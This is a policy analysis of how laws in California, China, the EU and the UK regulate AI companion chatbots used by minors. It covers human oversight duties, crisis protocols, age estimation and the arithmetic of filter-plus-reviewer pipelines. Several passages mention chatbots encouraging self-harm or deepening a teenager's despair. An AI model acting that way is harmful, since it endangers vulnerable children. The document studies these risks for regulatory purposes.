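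That standard is very hard for a language model to meet. A tester can show that a chatbot has encouraged self-harm, but it is much harder to show that no foreseeable conversation could lead it to do so. In his veto message, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Newsom warned that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether, and argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill in 2026. The resulting bill, SB 1119, covers more chatbots than AB 1064 would have, but requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent many of the same dangers.

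### China's emotional interaction test

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives emotional dependency as the main concern and cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

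The Measures apply to services for the public that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. The December 2025 draft lacked the word "continuous", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found it unclear whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. According to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which includes an English translation, the final version narrowed the scope and dropped a rule that a human must take over in extreme situations.

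The Measures exclude customer service, knowledge questions, work assistance, education and scientific research as long as they involve no continuous emotional interaction, so a provider can't avoid them by calling its companion chatbot an educational product. However, the Measures don't state how often or how intimately a user must talk to a service before the interaction counts as continuous and emotional. Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) address this problem in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on regulating these services more precisely. They propose combining a general definition with a list of examples. They also want providers to consider users' mental condition when identifying vulnerable people, which would help isolated children whom a "reasonable child" standard may overlook.

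Providers may not offer minors virtual intimate relationships, such as a virtual partner or relative, even with a parent's permission. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Providers must also give minors a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality.

A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service, adds human-like interaction to an existing one or makes major changes using new technology. It must also carry one out when the service passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Small services are not exempt, because launching a service requires an assessment regardless of its size. The assessment covers, among other things, users' ages, how long they use the service and how the provider identifies people in extreme distress.

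Unlike a Californian operator, the provider must send its report to the provincial cyberspace authority, which reviews such reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the premises. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is a small sum for a large technology company, so the authorities' power to stop a service is the more serious threat.

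Some companies acted before the rules took effect. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would disable customised agents in Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, and Qwen, according to Chen's *Are we human?* (2026). These agents let users turn a general chatbot into a tutor, a character or a companion with a fixed persona. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", but the shutdown date was the day the Measures took effect. ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that the notice also directed users to a separate companion app.

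### A tutor, a romantic companion and a general assistant

A homework app that explains fractions to a 13-year-old and remembers which ones she got wrong probably falls outside California's law if it brings every conversation back to mathematics, because it is hard to see how it could meet her social needs. If it will also discuss a quarrel with her best friend and ask about it the next day, it may well be a companion chatbot, regardless of its app store category. California's exclusion for productivity tools would not apply, because it covers only bots with no other use. China's exclusion for education might not apply either once the emotional conversations became continuous. Developers who want to stay outside both laws would have to restrict what their app can talk about.

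Both laws cover romantic companion apps. In China, the provider may not offer the romantic relationship to anyone under 18. California has no such ban, but an operator that admits children must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in them, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Those measures would remove most of what the app offers, so the operator's obvious choice is to admit only adults and check ages.

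The rules are less clear-cut for a companion chatbot that plays a friend. In China, a 15-year-old could probably use one in the special mode for minors, since a friend is neither a partner nor a relative. In California, the operator could let her use it too, but would have to try to stop the chatbot from claiming a unique understanding of her or flattering her excessively.

The laws differ most over a general assistant with memory, such as the chatbot that the 14-year-old confides in at night. California's definition probably covers it, because it can remember her and respond to her loneliness. AB 1064's final definition might not have covered it if the assistant never asked emotional questions unprompted. China's Measures apply if the company is providing continuous emotional interaction, but they don't clearly settle whether that includes a question-answering service that one girl happens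 to use that way. Removing custom personas, as Doubao and Qwen did, strengthens a company's argument that the Measures don't apply to what remains, even though the girl can still confide in the plain assistant. Removing the persona would probably not take the assistant outside California's definition.

### Other states and Congress

Legislators in American states introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Seemingly minor differences in definition can decide whether a product is covered. New York's 2025 law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted. California's law has no such conditions and is therefore slightly broader, according to the Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A 2026 Colorado law, separate from the state's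 disputed AI Act, goes further and requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. In many other states, Eichen and Leong note, protections for minors apply only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

Several federal bills would also regulate chatbots that children use. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff announced in June, is aimed at AI chatbot providers generally (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A July bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards for companion chatbots and prohibit them from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

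The House passed a wider package on children's online safety on 29 June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The committee unanimously approved one of the four proposals, the Kids Online Safety Act. Lawmakers would still have to reconcile it with the House's version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

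### The dispute over scope

Technology companies have mostly objected that these definitions are too broad and vague. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and its allies argued in their *Floor Alert on CA AB 1064* (2025) that unclear terms would thwart innovation and that the bill would interfere with children's constitutional right to receive information. They compared the bill to a California law on video games that the US Supreme Court had struck down.

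The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since nobody can say exactly when a chatbot becomes "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The best reply is in the legislative findings of AB 1064, which state that the design features of companion chatbots regularly appear in chatbots not built for companionship. If the law covered only products sold as companions, a company could avoid it by changing the advertising and keeping the memory and the warm personality. California has accepted unclear boundaries to prevent this, and that seems defensible while the duties are mostly assessments, default settings and reasonable precautions. It would be much harder to defend if the law banned every product inside the definition for children.

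The constitutional objection is stronger. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found SB 1119's notices and advertising limits narrow enough, but it did not analyse the rules on flattery and simulated romance in the same way. Those rules may be more open to challenge because they concern what a chatbot may express to a child.

Age checks are also disputed. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) describes age verification as an ineffective method copied from social media regulation. Industry groups add that it threatens privacy, which it could if a teenager had to upload identity documents to ask about homework. SB 1119 reduces this risk by relying on the device signal where it can. Even a coalition of the bill's opponents welcomed that choice, because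 companies would not have to build a second system. Browser users may still face more intrusive checks.

Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported SB 1119, responded to such proposals by arguing that parents cannot realistically keep up with every new control, and that strict default settings relieve them of the burden. Strict defaults have a clear advantage for a child whose parents don't know she uses a chatbot, because they apply without anyone switching them on.

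Opponents also asked California to wait for lessons from SB 243 before legislating again. Companies' first annual reports under that law are not due until July 2027. They will contain the number of crisis referrals and descriptions of protocols, which would be of little help in judging whether the definition covers the right products. Child-safety groups were already unwilling to wait in 2025. In Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California said lawmakers had to act immediately, citing whistleblowers who accuse technology companies of hiding evidence of harm.

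The objection most likely to change the law is that companies will face different rules in different states. Ambrose argues that this would complicate compliance without protecting children much better. The rules do not always conflict as much as the number of bills suggests, since Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age-estimation methods as California. Stan (2026), however, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft federal bill under negotiation in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the bill could displace SB 1119 before operators have to complete their first risk assessment.

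## The human checks that laws require while a system is in use

California's risk assessment and China's security assessment happen mostly before children use a product. Other rules determine whether a person must check the system once it is marking exams or talking to a child, and what that person can do about a mistake. The EU AI Act has the most detailed of these rules, though only for high-risk systems. Article 14 covers what the provider must build into the system, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do when using the system.

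### Article 14, clause by clause

*Article 14*, an entry in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For example, a teacher could hardly oversee an essay-marking tool that showed the marks without the essays.

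Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a school running the software on pupils much younger than those it was built for. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

Under paragraph 3, human oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build a safeguard into the software, such as withholding any mark far below a pupil's earlier ones until a teacher opens the essay. It can also specify a safeguard for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second teacher re-mark a sample. Either kind may be enough.

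Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

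Stopping the software during a faulty run, like the one in Massachusetts, could protect students whose essays had not yet been scored. The item on automation bias is probably the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a provider could try to meet it with a warning in the manual.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a camera at a school gate matches a visitor to a man whom a court has barred from seeing his daughter. Two members of staff would each have to confirm the match before the school could turn him away because of it. According to a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of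 them can be the person operating the system, and they can work for different organisations.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match could harm a child most. An unaccompanied 15-year-old whom a system misidentifies at a border may have no adult there to point out the mistake.

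### The power to override, and the staff to use it

Apart from the two-person rule, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI, likewise says that the duty concerns a person's ability to override the system, not a person's presence. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 calls for a person on the loop rather than in it. An essay-marking tool could therefore release thousands of marks that no teacher had read, as long as teachers could monitor it, reverse its marks and stop it.

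Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks such a standard is difficult to enforce. An inspector can find out whether a school appointed and trained an overseer, but cannot tell from that whether the overseer would notice a wrong mark. Bauer also argues that overseers lose this ability when the system is good. That is plausible, since a teacher who encounters one real error a term gets little practice at spotting them. Gaube and colleagues describe a related failure, in which an organisation creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

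Article 26 addresses part of this problem by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The July 2026 amendments left that duty unchanged, as the copy of the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. A school overseer who needed the head teacher's permission to change any mark would lack the necessary authority. "Support" presumably includes time, but the Act sets no staffing ratio or minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

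Deployers also have duties that are closer to continuous oversight than to case review. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the authorities. In an episode like the one in Lowell, a European education authority might have had to stop using the software as soon as it understood what the teacher had found.

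Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 26 doesn't mention telling parents, so a deployer might think it enough to notify the child, even one as young as eight.

Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This restriction applies even where the two-person rule does not.

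### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Until Articles 14 and 26 start to apply in December 2027, a pupil whose exam is marked by software has to rely on Article 22 of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

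In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this rule is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

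Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, according to Baum and Laux. If a person genuinely takes part in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer that they don't have under the AI Act, where adding one does not change a system's risk class. They may also be tempted to add a reviewer who does very little.

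The SCHUFA case concerned a similar arrangement. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew "strongly" on the score and a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by calling its work preparatory, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

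A pupil could try the same argument if a company's software proposed marks and teachers confirmed nearly all of them. That might not succeed, because the judgment concerned two separate businesses and a teacher's approval may count for more than a bank's routine refusal. The argument would be weaker against an agency whose staff often depart from the score, as supervisors in Allegheny County do. How often staff override the software could therefore become evidence of whether they or the software really made the decisions.

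The GDPR does not define meaningful human involvement. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This is stricter than the causal test that Baum and Laux propose, under which a compulsory signature puts a person in the loop even if signing has become a habit.

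Recital 71 of the GDPR adds that such a measure "should not concern a child". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, and Article 22 does not mention children. The 2018 guidance therefore does not treat the sentence as an absolute ban. It advises that, as a rule, organisations should not use the three exceptions to justify automated decisions about children, but accepts that such decisions may sometimes be necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

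A chatbot's replies to a 14-year-old who has stopped eating are probably not decisions in this sense. But the company's software might classify her as in danger and alert her parents or the police before anyone has read the conversation. That alert could affect her profoundly, and the CJEU's concept of a decision includes acts that "may affect the data subject in many ways". This is perhaps the best argument in EU law for having a person review a chatbot alert about a child. However, the CJEU's ruling concerned credit scores, so it does not settle the question, and the company would argue that the alert protects her welfare.

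### The UK's change of approach

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22. The section defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

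The bigger change is that most automated decisions no longer need to fit an exception. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the new approach "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them give their views and contest the result, and provide human intervention if asked. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

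If a college uses software alone to reject a 17-year-old's application, the law may now require a person to review it only after she objects. This suits children poorly, because many will never object. A college might still prefer to involve someone earlier so that the rejection isn't solely automated. A review after the rejection is sent provides a remedy but doesn't make the decision any less automated. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, as Chambers' *What Does the ICO's Warning Against Automated Decision-Making Mean for AI Recruitment* explains for hiring.

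The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies its draft guidance, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires human involvement after a decision has been made. Online platforms such as social networks must let users complain about decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

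The original decision can still be fully automatic. If software deletes a 15-year-old's post about recovering from self-harm because it resembles encouragement to self-harm, nobody has to look at the post until she complains. Staff can restore the post after seeing her complaint, but it stays down if she doesn't make one.

This rule does not cover private conversations with a chatbot, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that disseminates its users' information to the public. It might cover the part of a companion app where users publish characters for others to talk to. If it does, a teenager could use the rule to get human attention when a character is deleted, but not when a conversation with a character is dangerous.

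### What a Californian operator must "determine"

California's SB 1119 will require more once a chatbot conversation becomes dangerous. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must have a documented crisis protocol, including timely referral to an appropriate crisis service. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy, a further duty begins once the operator "determines" that a child's suicide or self-harm is a "credible and imminent threat". The operator must then do at least one of the following:

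1. notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notification would not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
2. give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent helpline

The law does not define "determines" or require a person to make the determination. An operator is usually a company, which could rely on a trained reviewer or on software that produces a risk score. The same protocol must also warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified "if the companion chatbot detects content or behavior" suggesting a risk. The legislature evidently expected automatic detection to lead to notifications, so an operator can plausibly comply without any employee reading the conversation. However, "credible and imminent" sounds like a judgement for a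 clinician, which gives some support to the view that a person should make it.

This may not matter much for the crisis-line option. Software can put a call button on the screen at three in the morning, when a reviewer might take an hour to reach the case, and a false alarm does the child little harm. Before notifying a parent, however, the operator has to consider whether doing so would endanger the child. A program that has read only a few messages about suicide probably could not tell whether that parent is violent.

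An operator can avoid that question by always offering the crisis line, and many probably will. The first person to learn of the danger would then be a counsellor who doesn't work for the operator, and only if the child contacted the line.

The duty also depends on what the operator concludes, and the crisis clause does not require it to have staff look for dangerous conversations. An injured child can sue over this clause, which may persuade some companies to employ reviewers, but others may worry that reviewers would give them knowledge they must then act on. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, unless it has already done so, and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

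Until July 2027, the only protocol that covers children is the one SB 243 requires for users of all ages. Under it, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but no person has to read what those users wrote.

### China's abandoned takeover rule

China considered a much stronger requirement in its draft rules of December 2025. If a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, providers would have had to take over the conversation manually and take steps to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The law firm William Fry notes in *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* that the draft framed this as a capability the service must have, not as a best-efforts obligation. Providers would also have had to cover their takeover arrangements in the security assessment.

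Under the final Article 13, as translated by Geopolitechs, a provider that discovers a user has developed extreme emotions must promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance" and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The article doesn't require a person to join the conversation. Article 9 requires providers to have content-management staff suited to the size and type of the service, but it doesn't require those staff to read any particular conversations.

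The argument for a human takeover is that a trained person could ask questions, judge the answers and stay until help arrived. A chatbot that has spent weeks encouraging a boy's despair is a bad choice to talk him out of it. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, report that Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI character. They call the instinct to have a human intervene understandable, but the requirement logistically complicated.

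Human review can be complicated to staff. If a hypothetical service had a million users a day and one in a thousand clearly mentioned self-harm, people would need to handle 1,000 conversations a day. At half an hour each, that is 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, before counting false alarms or extra night staff. A large company could afford this if it had to. It would be much harder for a start-up, and both would need people trained for crisis work.

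Singer and Sheehan also relay an objection from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum that a crisis could get worse if another person suddenly appears in a conversation the user thought was private. A child who confided in a chatbot because it wasn't a person might close the app. This seems the better objection, because money would not solve it. But it applies mainly to an unannounced takeover, and is weaker if the service has told the child beforehand that a person might step in, or lets the child accept or refuse. Gaube and colleagues add that in any handover from AI to a person, the person must understand the situation well enough to take control safely. Here that would mean reading at least part of the conversation first, while the child waits.

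Geopolitechs had expected the draft to be extremely difficult to turn into concrete compliance measures, and it interprets the removal of the takeover rule as pragmatism that leaves companies flexibility in how they respond. That is a fair reading, but the final rule still requires the call to the guardian without requiring the person who might have judged whether to make it. Unlike California's clause, Article 13 has no express exception for a child whom the call would put in danger. The provider's only apparent alternative to calling a dangerous guardian is to call a separate emergency contact, if the child has one.

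### Oversight laws and chatbot laws

Consumer chatbots mostly fall outside the laws that require human oversight, and the laws written for chatbots mostly do not require a person to review individual cases. For example, New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and disclose that they are not human, according to William Fry's summary. Software can do all of these. Texas's AI law instead prohibits certain uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour, and leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General.

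A 2025 Illinois law is a partial exception. It prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy, and that professional must review and approve any treatment plan the AI generates. The law therefore requires human review of individual cases, but only for therapy clients. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that a teenager uses as a therapist if nobody offers it as therapy. Other states may have gone further, given the number of chatbot bills they considered in 2026.

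European law has an exception too. Article 14 will generally apply to an AI companion that infers a child's mood from her voice. But Article 26 is written for deployers with staff, which a family at home does not have. Unless the company running the service counts as a deployer, oversight would depend on what the provider had built in.

The table compares who has to check what under each law.

| Law | Who checks | What they see | When | What they can do |
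|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Deployer's trained staff | The system's operation and outputs | During use, but not necessarily every decision | Override, reverse or stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people, separately | A biometric match | Before the deployer acts on it | Confirm or refuse to confirm |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person able to change the decision | All data relevant to the case | Before the decision, or on request if an exception applies | Change the decision |
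| UK rules since February 2026 | A person able to change the decision | The case and any objection | Before the decision takes effect, or after a challenge | Change the decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified platform staff | The user's complaint | After the complaint | Reverse the decision |
| California, SB 1119 | Operator; no person required | Not specified | On determining a credible and imminent threat | Notify a parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
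| China, Article 13 | Provider; no person required | Not specified | When a user clearly expresses suicidal intent | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| New York, companion law | Operator; no person required | Not specified | On detecting suicidal expression | Refer the user to a crisis service |

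## How a dangerous conversation reaches a human reviewer

Chatbot companies that employ people to review dangerous conversations use software to select the tiny share of users' writing that those reviewers see. The software estimates whether the user is a child, scores messages or whole conversations for risk, and compares each score with a threshold. It flags anything above the threshold and adds it to the reviewers' queue. The company can miss a child in danger at any of these steps, and the reviewers would have no way of knowing.

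### Estimating the user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the evidence is unclear, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers, and adults who get those settings by mistake can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that predictions can change, so an account may later move to the settings for teenagers.

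OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million children and teenagers with adult settings. The system may have improved since then. A company can usually reduce this error by treating more adults as minors, so a full account would also need the share of adults misclassified as minors.

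Software that estimates age from a face involves the same trade-off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests it in a scenario called Challenge 25, in which people must look at least 25 to pass as adults. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, in one update of the results, the best program wrongly passed about 1.7% of the people it should have stopped. Because of this margin, many adults in their early twenties have to prove their age some other way.

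A chatbot inside another company's app may have only the conversation from which to judge whether a user is a child. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested whether this can be done, using synthetic Chinese dialogues in which the users never stated their age. They made the adults hard to tell apart from children, for example by having them study for professional exams. A mention of school may also refer to the user's daughter or to a memory. Their method makes a language model quote the words that support its conclusion and check whom those words describe. This improved the F1 score for minors, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 6.37 percentage points over asking a model from the same family directly.

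Zhang and colleagues' system labelled the user as not a minor when the dialogue contained too little evidence, which is the opposite of OpenAI's default. They note that a real product could instead ask the user or apply a cautious policy. It probably should, because a child who reveals little would otherwise get no protection.

Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of American children aged 5 to 11 to general-purpose AI models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered yes in 2.5% to 42.5% of their valid responses, depending on the model and the recordings. They did worse with transcripts alone, when two of the three models judged more than half of a group of 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13. Many voice products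 still give the model only a transcript.

The same study shows how much an error rate depends on the way a company uses the model:

- **Retries.** In tests with background noise, one model was wrong in only 6.1% of responses. But it heard each child 27 times, and 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once.
- **Refusals.** Another model had an error rate of 42.5% on short clips when it answered. If the product treated every refusal as a child, the rate fell to 14.7%. If it treated every refusal as an adult, the rate rose to 80.1%.
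- **Software faults.** One version of a software library garbled the recordings before they reached the model. The model then estimated an average age of 36.8 for children who were 7 on average, and no error message appeared.

A company can limit the damage from these mistakes by scoring everyone's messages for suicide risk, whatever their apparent age. The system will then still flag a 13-year-old who has passed as an adult, but the reviewer may not realise that there is a parent to consider.

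### Scoring messages and conversations

The program that scores text for risk, usually called a classifier, estimates how likely a message or a longer stretch of conversation is to belong to a category such as self-harm. Scoring single messages is fast, but the meaning of a message often depends on what came before it. For example, "Who would look after my cat?" can signal suicide risk when it follows a week of messages about wanting to die, but would otherwise read as a question about a holiday.

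OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, its updates increased safe replies about suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT still fails. The tests also didn't measure whether a conversation would reach a human reviewer.

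Warning signs are also harder for AI models to detect when the language is indirect, and a teenager who half wants someone to notice may well write that way. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI for people in caregiving relationships, compared explicit statements such as "I want to die" with masked signals, such as not knowing "how much longer". Four general-purpose models detected an average of 36.9% of the explicit statements and 13.8% of the masked signals. These rates are a poor guide to current products because the test had only 17 scenarios, an AI model did the grading, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The gap is more informative, since all four models did worse on masked signals.

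Filters built for the purpose can do much better. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter from the health company Verily caught 99.0% of dangerous messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of safe ones, although the second figure rose on a new sample. In the same evaluation, the share of dangerous messages caught by a general-purpose safety filter from Nvidia ranged from 50.3% to 100%. The study is Verily's own, and a filter that performs well on prepared messages may not do as well in a product where dangerous messages are rare.

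### One million conversations

In a hypothetical example, users have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter screens every conversation. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest, and people review whatever it flags.

1. The filter flags 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so 10,890 go to reviewers. Precision is 8.3%, or about one in twelve.
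2. At five minutes each, the reviewers need about 908 hours, or 113 eight-hour shifts.
3. The reviewers recognise 85% of the dangerous conversations they see, which is 765. They also wrongly pass on 5% of the harmless ones, which makes about 500 false alarms.

In all, 235 dangerous conversations lead to no action. The filter never flagged 100 of them, and the reviewers dismissed the other 135.

When a case needs a yes from both checks before anyone acts, the rates multiply:

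combined sensitivity = filter's sensitivity × reviewers' sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

combined false positive rate = filter's rate × reviewers' rate = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

In this example, review removes about 95% of the false alarms and raises precision from 8.3% to about 60%. Reviewers see only the conversations that the filter flags, so they cannot find the 100 dangerous ones it missed. Even perfect reviewers would find only the other 900, and real reviewers miss some of those too. Adding reviewers after a filter therefore makes the alarms more reliable but never increases the number of dangerous conversations found.

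The multiplication assumes that the filter and the reviewer err independently. Among dangerous conversations, and separately among harmless ones, reviewers would have to be equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the filter flagged the conversation. This is seldom exactly true. The harmless conversations that a filter flags tend to look dangerous, such as dark song lyrics or a short story about suicide, and people may misjudge them more often too. Reviewers with automation bias may also trust the flag. On the other hand, the dangerous conversations that the filter flags may be the obvious ones, which are easier than average for reviewers to judge. A company can avoid the assumption by measuring its reviewers' accuracy on flagged conversations.

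Stewart and colleagues counted a speaker as over 13 only if a model answered yes when asked whether the speaker was over 13 and separately estimated an age of 13 or more. This brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and study, because the two questions tended to produce errors on different responses. A child who kept trying could still get through.

Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge these filters. A filter that flagged nothing would correctly classify 99.9% of the million conversations. Even Verily's filter, at its published rates, would send reviewers about 7,990 harmless conversations along with 990 dangerous ones, a precision of 11%.

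### What a lower threshold costs

One way to catch more of the 100 missed conversations is to lower the threshold so that weaker signs trigger a flag. Suppose this raises the filter's sensitivity to 95% and its false positive rate to 3%, and the reviewers perform as before.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 10,890 | 30,920 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 908 hours | 2,577 hours |
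| Dangerous conversations found | 765 | about 808 |
| False alarms passed on | about 500 | about 1,500 |

The company finds about 43 more dangerous conversations, and reviewers spend about 39 hours for each one found. That could still be worth the money if it saves children's lives, but about 1,000 more false alarms also reach parents, crisis services or the police.

If the company lowered the threshold without hiring anyone, reviewers would have less than two minutes per conversation. If the hurry reduced their sensitivity from 85% to below about 80%, they would find fewer dangerous conversations than at the original threshold.

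This limit has appeared in a real service. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. A language model judged each conversation four times. For the September 2025 batch, psychologists reviewed the 276 conversations that the model had flagged at least once and that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45 of them.

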